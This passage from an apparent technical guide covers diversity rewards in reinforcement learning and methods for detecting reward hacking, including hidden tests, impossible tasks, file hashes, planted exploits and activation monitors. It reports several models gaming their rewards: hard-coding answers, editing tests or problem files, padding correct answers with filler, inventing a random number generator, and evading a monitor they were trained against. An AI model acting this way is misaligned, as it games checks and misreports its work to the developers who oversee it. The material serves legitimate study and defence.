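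Reading samples is slow, but it exposed the nonsense behind the higher diversity score in Kong and colleagues' training runs. If 5% of rollouts have a fault, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. The rollouts that contribute most to the diversity score are also worth reading, because degenerate text may be concentrated there. A reader can also check for template collapse by repeating the matching test by hand, which means covering the prompts, reading one trace from each, and trying to work out which question it was meant to answer.

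## What happens when a diversity score is added to the reward

A diversity score that works well for monitoring can fail as a training target. Distinct-n, for example, gives random words the top score. If a developer only logs distinct-n, training doesn't push the policy to raise it, so this flaw matters only if the policy happens to write random words. Once the score is part of the reward, training reinforces anything that raises it, including text that scores well only because the metric is flawed.

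Suppose one rollout in a hundred contains filler that raises its diversity score from 0.2 to 0.9. The batch average rises from 0.200 to 0.207, which would be too small to see on a chart. But if diversity is part of the reward, and one of eight otherwise equal rollouts in a group contains the filler, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38.

### Rewarding variety of meaning

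Li, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the wallet experiment described earlier, trained models with a method called DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning). Like NoveltyBench, DARLING uses a classifier to group equivalent answers. For chat requests, the team trained the classifier on pairs of answers that people had compared, and it matched human judgement on 78% of 100 new pairs. For maths, a second classifier decides whether two solutions use similar strategies. Its 89% accuracy measures agreement with labels from another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

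An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers to the same prompt that fall outside its cluster. In the paper's example, two of four short jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each use a different idea. Two of the three other jokes fall outside a bug joke's cluster, so each bug joke scores 2/3. The remaining jokes share a cluster with no other joke, so each scores 1.

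DARLING multiplies this score by the quality reward. If all four jokes have a quality of 0.9, the bug jokes receive 0.6 and the others 0.9. The method subtracts the group average but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.15 and +0.15. With quality alone, all four advantages would be zero. Multiplying by the diversity score can therefore provide a training signal when every answer to a maths problem is correct, but not when every answer is wrong.

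The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts. In the next table, "distinct answers" is the average number of clusters per prompt on NoveltyBench. The win rate is the length-corrected one from AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Training | Distinct answers | Distinct-4 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
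| 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| 8B | DARLING | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| 70B | None | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| 70B | DARLING | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

GRPO reduced the smaller model's number of distinct answers by 61%, but distinct-4 fell by only 1.1 points. In the larger model, the number of distinct answers fell by 22% while distinct-4 rose by 2.9 points. A developer tracking only distinct-4 would have missed both losses and concluded that the larger model had become more diverse.

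DARLING also improved quality, but part of that improvement came from removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When Li and colleagues made only that change to ordinary GRPO, the smaller model's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, about 60% of the way to DARLING's. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of DARLING's gain in variety came from the diversity reward.

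The maths results provide a check that doesn't depend on the classifier. With Qwen3-4B-Base, DARLING averaged 26.9% pass@1 on four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and 61.0% pass@128, compared with 53.4%. With the 14-billion-parameter version, DARLING's pass@128 was 10.2 points higher than GRPO's.

### Rewarding variety of wording

To test whether a simple word count would work as well, the team replaced the classifier's score with the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appear in no other answer in the group. The chat results below are for the 8B Llama model, and the maths results are averages for Qwen3-4B-Base.

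| Reward | Win rate | Distinct answers | Maths pass@1 | Maths pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only (GRPO) | 48.7% | 2.08 | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| Quality × four-word diversity | 53.8% | 3.59 | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Quality × classifier diversity (DARLING) | 55.2% | 5.49 | 26.9% | 61.0% |

On chat tasks, the word-based reward roughly matched DARLING's quality and produced more distinct answers than GRPO, but fewer than the untrained model's 5.28.

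In maths, the policy trained with the diversity score had lower first-attempt accuracy than GRPO. The difference is less than a point, three of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems, and pass@128 was slightly higher than GRPO's, so the scores alone are weak evidence of harm. The outputs are more informative. Li and colleagues found that the policy often raised its diversity score by switching languages or commenting on the problem's difficulty. In one rollout, it gave its final answer and then added sections on challenges encountered, lessons learned and a rating of the question's difficulty.

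The maths reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so multiplying the diversity score by it already gave wrong answers no credit for diversity. But the policy could still increase its reward by adding irrelevant text to a correct answer. If a solution contains 200 four-word sequences and 100 are unique to it, its diversity score is 0.50. Adding filler with another 200 unique sequences raises the score to 300/400, or 0.75, which increases the reward by half without changing the mathematics.

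### A capped bonus for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, also reward diversity without a learned classifier, but limit how much it can contribute. Their method, DIVER, uses two scores. *Textual diversity* compares answer $o_i$ with each of the other answers in a group of $G$:

$$\text{TD}(o_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\text{BLEU}(o_i,o_j)\big)$$

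*Equational diversity* is the share of an answer's formulas that occur in no other answer in the group:

$$\text{ED}(o_i) = \frac{|F_i \setminus F_{-i}|}{|F_i|}$$

Here $F_i$ is the set of formulas in the answer and $F_{-i}$ is the set of formulas in all the other answers. An answer with five formulas, two of which occur elsewhere, scores 0.6, and an answer with no formulas scores 0. A program finds formulas by their typesetting marks. In a check of five answers, it found 87 of the 95 formulas. The program compares formulas as text, so renaming a variable can make an old formula count as new.

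The reward for a correct answer with diversity $d$ is

$$r' = 1 + \lambda \min(d, \sigma)$$

and a wrong answer receives 0. The team set $\lambda$ to 0.1, reducing it during training, and $\sigma$ to 0.65. Diversity above 0.65 therefore earns nothing extra, and the whole bonus is at most 0.065. In the filler example, the cap would cut the rewarded increase in diversity from 0.25 to 0.15.

Hu and colleagues tested the restriction to correct answers by comparing four versions of the bonus, given for correct answers only, for wrong answers only, for all answers, or for all answers with a length penalty. Rewarding wrong answers or all answers made test accuracy fall sharply, while answers grew far longer as the policy collected larger diversity bonuses. The length penalty controlled length but did not restore accuracy. Only the version that gave the bonus just for correct answers avoided the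 problem. This is good evidence for the restriction, but none of the four versions tests the cap.

GRPO's normalization may explain why even a small bonus for wrong answers can do so much damage. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and receive bonuses equal to their diversity scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The most diverse answer gets an advantage of 1.67, close to the 1.73 that a single correct answer would get in a group of four. Multiplying all the bonuses by 0.1 doesn't change its advantage, because GRPO divides by the bonuses' standard deviation. On problems the policy can't solve, the reward would reinforce only diversity.

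The team also offers a proof, based on a standard result about reward shaping, that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. That result covers bonuses that cancel out over a complete attempt, but DIVER's bonus for a complete answer depends on its diversity, so two equally correct answers can earn different totals. The correctness rule gives the simpler guarantee that no amount of diversity can lift a wrong answer above a right one.

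DIVER averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. The less accurate GRPO policy was more diverse on every measure, with higher textual diversity (0.81 against 0.70), higher equational diversity (0.58 against 0.48) and more varied embeddings. Hu and colleagues take the agreement between their scores and the embeddings as evidence that the scores capture meaning, but the comparison covers only four training methods.

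### Adding, multiplying and gating

Developers can combine quality and diversity scores by adding them, multiplying them, or *gating*, which counts diversity only when quality reaches a threshold. The table applies each method to five invented answers. The gated score adds diversity only if quality is at least 0.5.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Added | Multiplied | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
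| Good, familiar idea | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Good, new idea | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| Weak, new idea | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| Gibberish | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Good, familiar idea with filler | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.72 | 1.7 |

Adding the diversity score to the quality score ranks gibberish above a good answer with a familiar idea. Multiplying them does too, because the quality model gave the gibberish 0.2 instead of zero. Gating ranks the gibberish last. But the familiar answer with filler comes first under all three methods, because its quality is high and only its diversity score is wrong, an error that no way of combining the scores can correct.

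Adding a diversity score to the reward also requires choosing its weight. If diversity counts for a tenth as much as quality, the good familiar answer scores 0.92 and the good new one 0.87, so the reward favours the familiar answer again. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes diversity bonuses for such fragile trade-offs. It proposes training against a range of plausible rewards instead, on the grounds that varied answers are rational when the right reward is uncertain.

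Whether quality and diversity are added or multiplied may matter less in practice than the table suggests. When Li and colleagues put the two on a common scale and added them, the 8B model gave 5.23 distinct answers per prompt and had a win rate of 53.2%, compared with 5.49 answers and 55.2% for multiplication. They chose multiplication mainly because it doesn't require a weight.

The diversity weight mattered more in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles. Adding the diversity score to the reward with a weight of 1 increased variety only modestly. Weights of 10 and 100 increased it much more, but general accuracy fell when the model answered in its different roles. That accuracy collapsed when diversity was the only reward.

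The paper's own method sets a separate gate threshold for each prompt, based on a reward model's scores for five answers from the starting model. An answer that passes earns diversity credit for its distance from the nearest other answer, so two identical answers earn none. The reward also includes penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. Without the language penalty, quality sometimes fell despite the gate because the policy mixed languages.

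A gate can also reward an ordinary answer for originality. If three of four answers are gibberish, the ordinary one looks highly original because it differs from them. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite training examples, avoids this by measuring diversity only among valid outputs. It sets the diversity reward to zero if fewer than two outputs are valid.

### Whether a learned measure can be gamed

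DARLING's examples give some reason to doubt that a classifier that compares meanings is harder to fool than a word count. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the untrained 70B model answered 53 four times. After training, it answered 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of the answers it claimed to use a cryptographically strong random number generator. The numbers are more varied, but the model had no such generator in the exchange. Inventing explanations is also an easy way to make two identical choices look different. But Li and colleagues count such differences as real variety, as they did with the two Bellroy answers, so their examples don't show whether the policy was exploiting the classifier.

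Their chat evaluation can't settle it either. The classifier in the reward and the NoveltyBench classifier, which counted distinct answers after training, both learned from the same human judgements, so they may share mistakes.

Other teams have since retrained DARLING, with less impressive results. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B and measured diversity with embeddings from a model not used in training. On a scale of 0 to 100, quality rose from 90.5 to 93.6, while embedding diversity fell from 12.3 to 11.7. The number of distinct clusters among 64 answers rose from 18.1 to 20.5, a change well within the margins of error. The answers became longer and more heavily formatted, and their style changed more than under either of the other methods tested.

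One would expect this pattern if the policy had learned to make answers look different to the classifier without offering new ideas. But the comparison omits the training classifier's own scores, so the policy may have failed to raise them. It also omits a model trained for quality alone. In the original 8B experiment, DARLING barely exceeded the untrained model's variety but prevented the loss that GRPO caused, and it may have prevented a similar loss here.

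*Forty Shades of Blue* reports more worrying results after retraining DARLING on the paper's own mixture of prompts. On a test where the model proposes plausible future research papers, embedding diversity rose from 0.16 to 0.54, while quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 84.5% to 63.5%. With training prompts like those in the original study, diversity on the research test reached only 0.19 and quality stayed at 4.03, so the damage depended heavily on the training data. It isn't clear from these scores whether the extra variety came from nonsense.

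There is more direct evidence that embeddings, which are also learned, can be exploited. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, rewarded embedding diversity together with correct final answers on maths problems. The policy learned to give the correct answer and then add random content. The same exploit defeated the four-word score, so measuring meaning instead of wording doesn't prevent it. The team tried also rewarding similarity to the prompt, but the policy exploited that too. The problem disappeared when a reward model judged the whole response instead of only the final answer.

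A policy can also exploit an embedding score with sensible answers. In a test that asked for a travel destination, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues rewarded the average distance between pairs of answers, and two cities came to dominate the recommendations. Average distance can be higher for two repeated answers than for four different ones. Suppose a policy gives two answers twice each, and their embeddings point in opposite directions. Four of the six pairings have a cosine distance of 2 and the other two have 0, for an average of 1.33. Four different answers with mutually perpendicular embeddings have an average distance of only 1.

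The team's alternative score uses a determinant, which measures the volume that the embeddings span:

$$\log\det(L + I)$$

Here $L$ is the table of similarities between answers and $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding $I$ keeps the score from falling towards minus infinity when answers are nearly identical. The four perpendicular answers now score 2.77 and the two opposite pairs 1.61. With this reward, the model recommended a wider range of cities. The determinant corrects the preference for two clusters, but it can't distinguish a new idea from random text with an unusual embedding.

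A developer can check for gaming during a run by scoring the same rollouts with both the rewarded diversity measure and a second one that shares neither its model nor its training labels. If the rewarded measure keeps rising while the second stays flat, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. The developer should also compare diversity with and without the text after the final answer, since filler there can distort both measures.

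## Finding reward hacking with tests and other automatic signals

A second diversity measure can reveal that a policy is exploiting a diversity bonus. Developers can test for hacking of the task reward in the same way, by scoring the rollouts again with a check that the policy can't access or change. Where no such check exists, they can look for weaker signs, such as longer answers or a sudden rise in reward, and for signals from inside the model.

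### Held-out tests

A *held-out test* is one that the policy never sees. A program that merely memorizes the visible tests should fail it. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the *reward hacking gap* as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed. Their 30 programming tasks range from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a hidden test runs a query that does both. A reference program passes every test, so a gap of zero is possible.

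The coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was a lookup table of test inputs. But other failures came from features that worked separately and didn't share data properly, a mistake that an honest programmer with limited skill would also make. Weaker models had larger gaps, which limited skill explains at least as well as cheating does. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but it doesn't reliably show how often agents cheat.

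Suppose a trained policy's programs pass the visible tests on 90% of problems and the hidden tests on 60%. The 30-point gap could come from cheating, but it could also come from ordinary bugs or from hidden tests that are harder, have wrong expected answers or run into a time limit.

The starting model gives a baseline for the gap between visible and hidden pass rates. Suppose its programs passed the visible tests on 50% of problems and the hidden tests on 40%, and every program that passed the hidden tests also passed the visible ones. Then 80% of the programs that passed the visible tests also passed the hidden ones. If the trained policy passes the visible tests on 90% of problems, the same rate would put it at 72% on the hidden tests, a gap of 18 points. If it passes the hidden tests on only 60%, the gap is 12 points larger than the baseline predicts. Newly solved problems, which are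 probably harder, may account for some of those 12 points, but someone has to read the programs to explain the rest.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested three commercial coding agents on 145 problems with clear specifications. Nine of the 435 submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. The researchers read these nine and found that two had hard-coded answers, three used a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general, and four were honest attempts. Each honest attempt failed only one hidden test, so the number of failed tests is worth logging.

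Held-out tests also missed some cases. Three shortcuts passed every test because the tests covered the problem poorly, and some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests. *Countdown-Code* calculates its hacking rate only over programs that pass the visible tests, because a weak model that never passes would otherwise appear not to hack. This rate is right for measuring how much reward comes from hacking, but it leaves out failed attempts like those hard-coded programs.

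### Tasks with no honest solution

If a task can't be solved honestly, any pass is evidence of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds such tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs from real software projects. A language model alters the tests in one of two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected result, so that the test expects $f(2) = 5$ when the specification implies 4. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

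To check the altered SWE-bench tests, the team ran them on the known correct fix and on an empty one. If either passed, the task wasn't impossible, so the team removed it. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so the team didn't check its tasks this way.

GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, its rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The loosest prompt asked for a program that followed the specification and passed all the tests, so a model that passed was arguably obeying half of a contradictory request. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help reduced its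 rate from 54% to 9%.

A cheating rate measured on impossible tasks therefore depends on both the model and its instructions. It doesn't estimate how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks, which can be solved honestly. The rate is useful during training because the developer can measure it again at every checkpoint. The developer should never train the model on these impossible tasks, because only rollouts that cheat could earn a reward on them.

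Some training sets contain impossible tasks by accident. Gabor and colleagues found nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. Removing broken tests may therefore prevent some hacking as well as making it easier to measure.

### File checks

Many hacks in coding tasks require the policy to change a file it should have left alone, such as the test program. The developer can detect such changes by comparing the file's *hash* before and after the rollout. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it.

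*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) combined this check with a log of every file the agent opened and a trusted recalculation of the score. The agents trained small machine learning models and could edit the program that reported the result. Without any instruction to cheat, they tried to alter that program in half of the episodes, and none opened the test data during training. The episodes were split evenly between two agent set-ups, so one set-up that nearly always edited the program could account for the whole figure. Scoring with a protected copy of the program stopped the edits from affecting the result and added 25% to 31% to the median running time.

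The detectors raised no false alarms in 960 control episodes. However, the control agent made no edits, so these episodes don't test the main difficulty, which is telling honest edits from dishonest ones. In the 480 control episodes where the agent could have edited the scoring program, the reported and trusted scores disagreed 11 times even though it made no edits. Atinafu and Cohen therefore label a mismatch "inconclusive" unless the hash or the file log also shows interference.

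A model can also change files for reasons other than reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini deleted the test program in six cases, and its solution was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think the model had learned to clean up test files after finishing a task.

The developer also has to watch the right files. In *Countdown-Code*, one trained model with 7 billion parameters cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. Another, with 3 billion parameters, never edited the test, but in about 60% of its rollouts it changed the target number in the problem file to one it could reach. Hashing only the test file would have caught nearly all of the larger model's hacks and none of the smaller model's.

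### Planted exploits

A developer can plant known loopholes and log their use instead of looking for unknown ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with text versions of games such as Wordle and Battleship. The model plays the game and can browse a simulated file system that contains the exploits. The researchers tested 12 models on 21 games, with five trajectories of three consecutive games for each.

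| Planted exploit | Action that counts as a hack | Average hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | Reading it | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game's code | Using it | 34.8% |
| File with the opponent's instructions | Reading it | 17.5% |
| File that feeds text to the opponent | Writing to it | 3.8% |

Averaged over the four exploits, the hacking rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A trajectory counts as hacked if the model uses an exploit in any of its three games. A model with an independent 5% chance of hacking in each game would have a rate of 14.3% by this definition, so these figures aren't comparable with rates per task.

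The log records exactly what the model did, but not why. The prompt didn't forbid looking at other files, and a model might open one just to see what it contains. Bugs are even easier to trigger by accident. In Minesweeper, for example, revealing the same square twice exposes the mines. Accidents may partly explain why bugs had the highest rate. But Roth and colleagues point out that a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, which is hard to explain by chance. For most models, hack rates also rose with the difficulty of the game, as we would expect if the models turned to exploits when honest play was failing.

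Planted exploits test whether a policy will use a loophole, but they don't show whether the real training environment has one. *BenchShield* (2026) makes the same distinction in agent benchmarks. It analyses the task files for possible loopholes and uses records of each run to establish whether an agent used them.

### Warning signs in the text and the reward curve

For essays, advice and other tasks without tests, the signals that are easy to compute are statistical. They help in deciding which rollouts to read, but each can also appear without reward hacking.

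*Answer length* can rise because a grader favours long answers or because the policy has learned to reason for longer on hard problems. Length may also fail to reveal hacking. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared honest answers with answers that relied on a leaked solution or a guess, and found that the numbers of characters, words and sentences did not clearly separate the two groups.

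*Repeated phrases* are a better clue to reward hacking when they are claims about the answer's quality, as with the rubric-trained policy described earlier, which kept asserting that its answers met the criteria. But a policy may also repeat a phrase because the prompt requires a fixed format. To check whether the grader rewards the phrase, researchers can add it to old answers and rerun the training grader. If the average score of 100 answers rises from 0.60 to 0.75, for example, the grader is rewarding the phrase.

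*Keyword and pattern matching* searches for particular hacks. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists signals for coding agents, including changes to tests or expected outputs, code that treats the visible sample inputs as special cases, and reasoning about hidden tests or the grader. All of these also occur in honest work. A bug fix may require updating an outdated test, a sample input may really be a special case, and a careful agent may mention hidden tests while trying to generalize its program.

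*A sudden jump in reward* can mean that the policy has found an exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, several models first learned from worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained cheating. They began reinforcement learning with almost no hacking and learned the exploit within 100 steps. In two of them, the hacking rate peaked at 80% to 90% during training. A jump can also have an innocent cause, such as an easier batch of problems, a repair to the grader or a policy that has just learned the required answer format. A smooth curve doesn't rule out hacking, because hacking can spread slowly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it reached 92% by step 20 on maths problems with leaked answers, but took 300 steps to reach 81% on programming problems. To date the onset of hacking, researchers need a stated criterion as well as the curve.

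### Distance from the starting model

A policy that exploits a grader may drift far from its starting model, so developers also track the KL divergence between the two. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of overoptimization, which means pushing a proxy reward so far that true quality suffers.

Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on the results. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gain in the gold score followed

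$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning, and

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of $n$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ in the first formula, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36, and falls back to its starting level at 54.6. The team proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve fitted after the fact.

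The same study explains why KL divergence is a poor signal of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so no single distance works as a warning threshold for both methods. Some changes to a policy increase the distance without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a very small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance.

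*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not relieve the overoptimization. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the drift penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured didn't appear to have such errors.

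Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $N$ random draws from a bell curve lies at most about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. If $p$ is 0.5, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and raises the limit on the gain by only 41%. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift can't raise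 this limit and risks overoptimization.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the gold standard is itself a reward model, the fit is weak evidence about human judgement. The law also covers only learned reward models, not test programs that a policy can edit.

Successful learning can move a model far from its starting point without any hacking, which is why *DAPO* drops the drift penalty. A developer can use this distance to decide when to run a better check, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of hacking.

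### Gradient fingerprints

A policy may use a leaked answer and still write a plausible solution, in which case the text gives little away. Wang and colleagues look instead at the *gradient*, the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make a given response more likely. Their method has five steps:

1. Select the five layers of the model that change its internal representation the most.
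2. Attach small sets of extra parameters to those layers and compute the gradient of each response for those parameters only.
3. Compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random projection, and scale the result to length 1. This is the response's *fingerprint*.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters.
5. Inspect the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacks.

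A response's score depends on its squared distances to the honest centre, $d^+$, and the hacking centre, $d^-$:

$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+}+e^{-d^-}}$$

If those distances are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.65, which points to hacking.

The team tested this on maths and programming problems whose prompts contained the disguised answer, and on multiple-choice logic problems that a policy can guess. For the maths and programming problems, they identified hacks by replacing the right hint with a wrong one. A response counted as a hack if it was correct with the right hint and failed with the wrong one. For the logic problems, they used GPT-5 to judge the reasoning.

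They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the detector flags. One baseline was a language model that read the reasoning. The other was TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the policy can give the rewarded answer.

| Task | Gradient fingerprints | TRACE | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
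| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |

On maths, the fingerprints detected hacking from the earliest checkpoints, when the two baselines had F1 scores of at most 53% and 43%. These scores need careful interpretation because F1 depends on how common hacks are. If half of all responses are hacks, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 67%. The swapped-hint test provides better evidence that the method works. On maths, 88% of the responses the method selected as honest passed this test, compared with 71% for TRACE.

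The method works without a list of exploits, but it needs a batch with plenty of both hacking and non-hacking responses, and someone who can recognize a hack in the samples. Its F1 fell once hacks exceeded 90% of responses, because the clustering favours groups of similar size. The same weakness should affect batches in which hacks are rare, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

Labelling the clusters also relies partly on a model's judgment, because the team used a strong language model as the inspector. On programming problems, the inspector judged 94% to 100% of the honest cluster's samples to be honest, but only 55% to 59% were honest by the swapped-hint test. The inspector still chose the right cluster, since only about 9% of the other cluster's samples were honest.

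### A monitor prepared before hacking appears

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) prepared their detector before the policy began to hack. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that almost never hacked in their programming environment. They had another language model write examples of three kinds: using an exploit, considering an exploit but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly without considering one. They fed this text through the starting model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute for each token.

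The monitor is a small network that compresses the activations up to each token into a short list of numbers. The researchers trained it both to predict the next list and to make the first number indicate hacking. They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack over 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.995 on individual tokens. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hack above a random honest example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 0.995 figure excludes passages that only consider an exploit, which are probably the hardest to classify. The monitor flagged a whole response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. It caught all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the 275 others. It outperformed two simpler detectors trained on the same data: a linear probe, which takes a weighted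 sum of the activations, and a score based on the difference between average hacking and honest activations.

The *false-positive rate*, the share of honest responses that a detector flags, was therefore 5.1%. That is low when half of the responses are hacks. If only 10 in 1,000 responses were hacks, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms along with the 10 correct ones. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the alarm threshold of its activation probe at a 5% false-positive rate, so the probe would have the same problem early in a run. The probe learns from data outside the training environment, so its false-positive rate could also change on the real rollouts.

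Training a policy against a monitor can make the monitor stop detecting reward hacking. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the policy directly to lower the monitor's score, the monitor no longer flagged known hacked responses by step 720. It still caught nearly all of them when they used it only to reduce the reward.

### Why a list of known hacks misses new ones

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor needs no examples from the hacking policy, but its designers must know which exploits to expect. The environment had three known weaknesses: a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the test process with a success code, or alter the test report. The main experiment shows that the monitor still works on a later version of the model, but not whether it would detect an unfamiliar exploit.

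The evaluation also can't recognize new exploits, because it used fixed rules that searched the final answers for known ones. A response with a new exploit would be labelled honest, so flagging it would count as a false alarm and missing it would count as a correct decision. A language model labelled 10 of the 14 false alarms as containing exploit-related reasoning. In one, the policy had committed to an exploit but ended without submitting any code.

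ImpossibleBench shows that a narrow list of checks can miss many kinds of cheating. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheating, so a check for changed files would have caught most of it. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, programs that change their answer based on how often a test has called them, and special cases for particular tests. Each of these three methods accounted for more than 14% of their cheating, and a check for changed files would have missed them all.

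Held-out tests and exact true rewards don't depend on a list of known exploits, because they measure whether the work is correct. If a detector does depend on one, a developer can estimate how well it will catch new exploits by leaving a known exploit out of its training data and measuring how often the detector catches it.

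## Regrading answers with a stronger model

Medical advice, essays and scientific explanations can't be checked with hidden tests, so an independent check means having another model grade them. The training grader has to grade every rollout, so developers usually pick a cheap model. A *reference grader* is a stronger or independent model that grades only a sample of answers and plays no part in training.

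### Two scores for the same answers

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside a few hundred prompts that the policy won't train on.
2. Save a checkpoint every 20 to 50 training steps and have it answer all of them.
3. Grade each answer with both the training grader and the reference grader, using the same rubric and instructions.
4. Plot the two average scores against the training step.

The second curve is necessary because the training grader's own score is bound to rise, as *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out.

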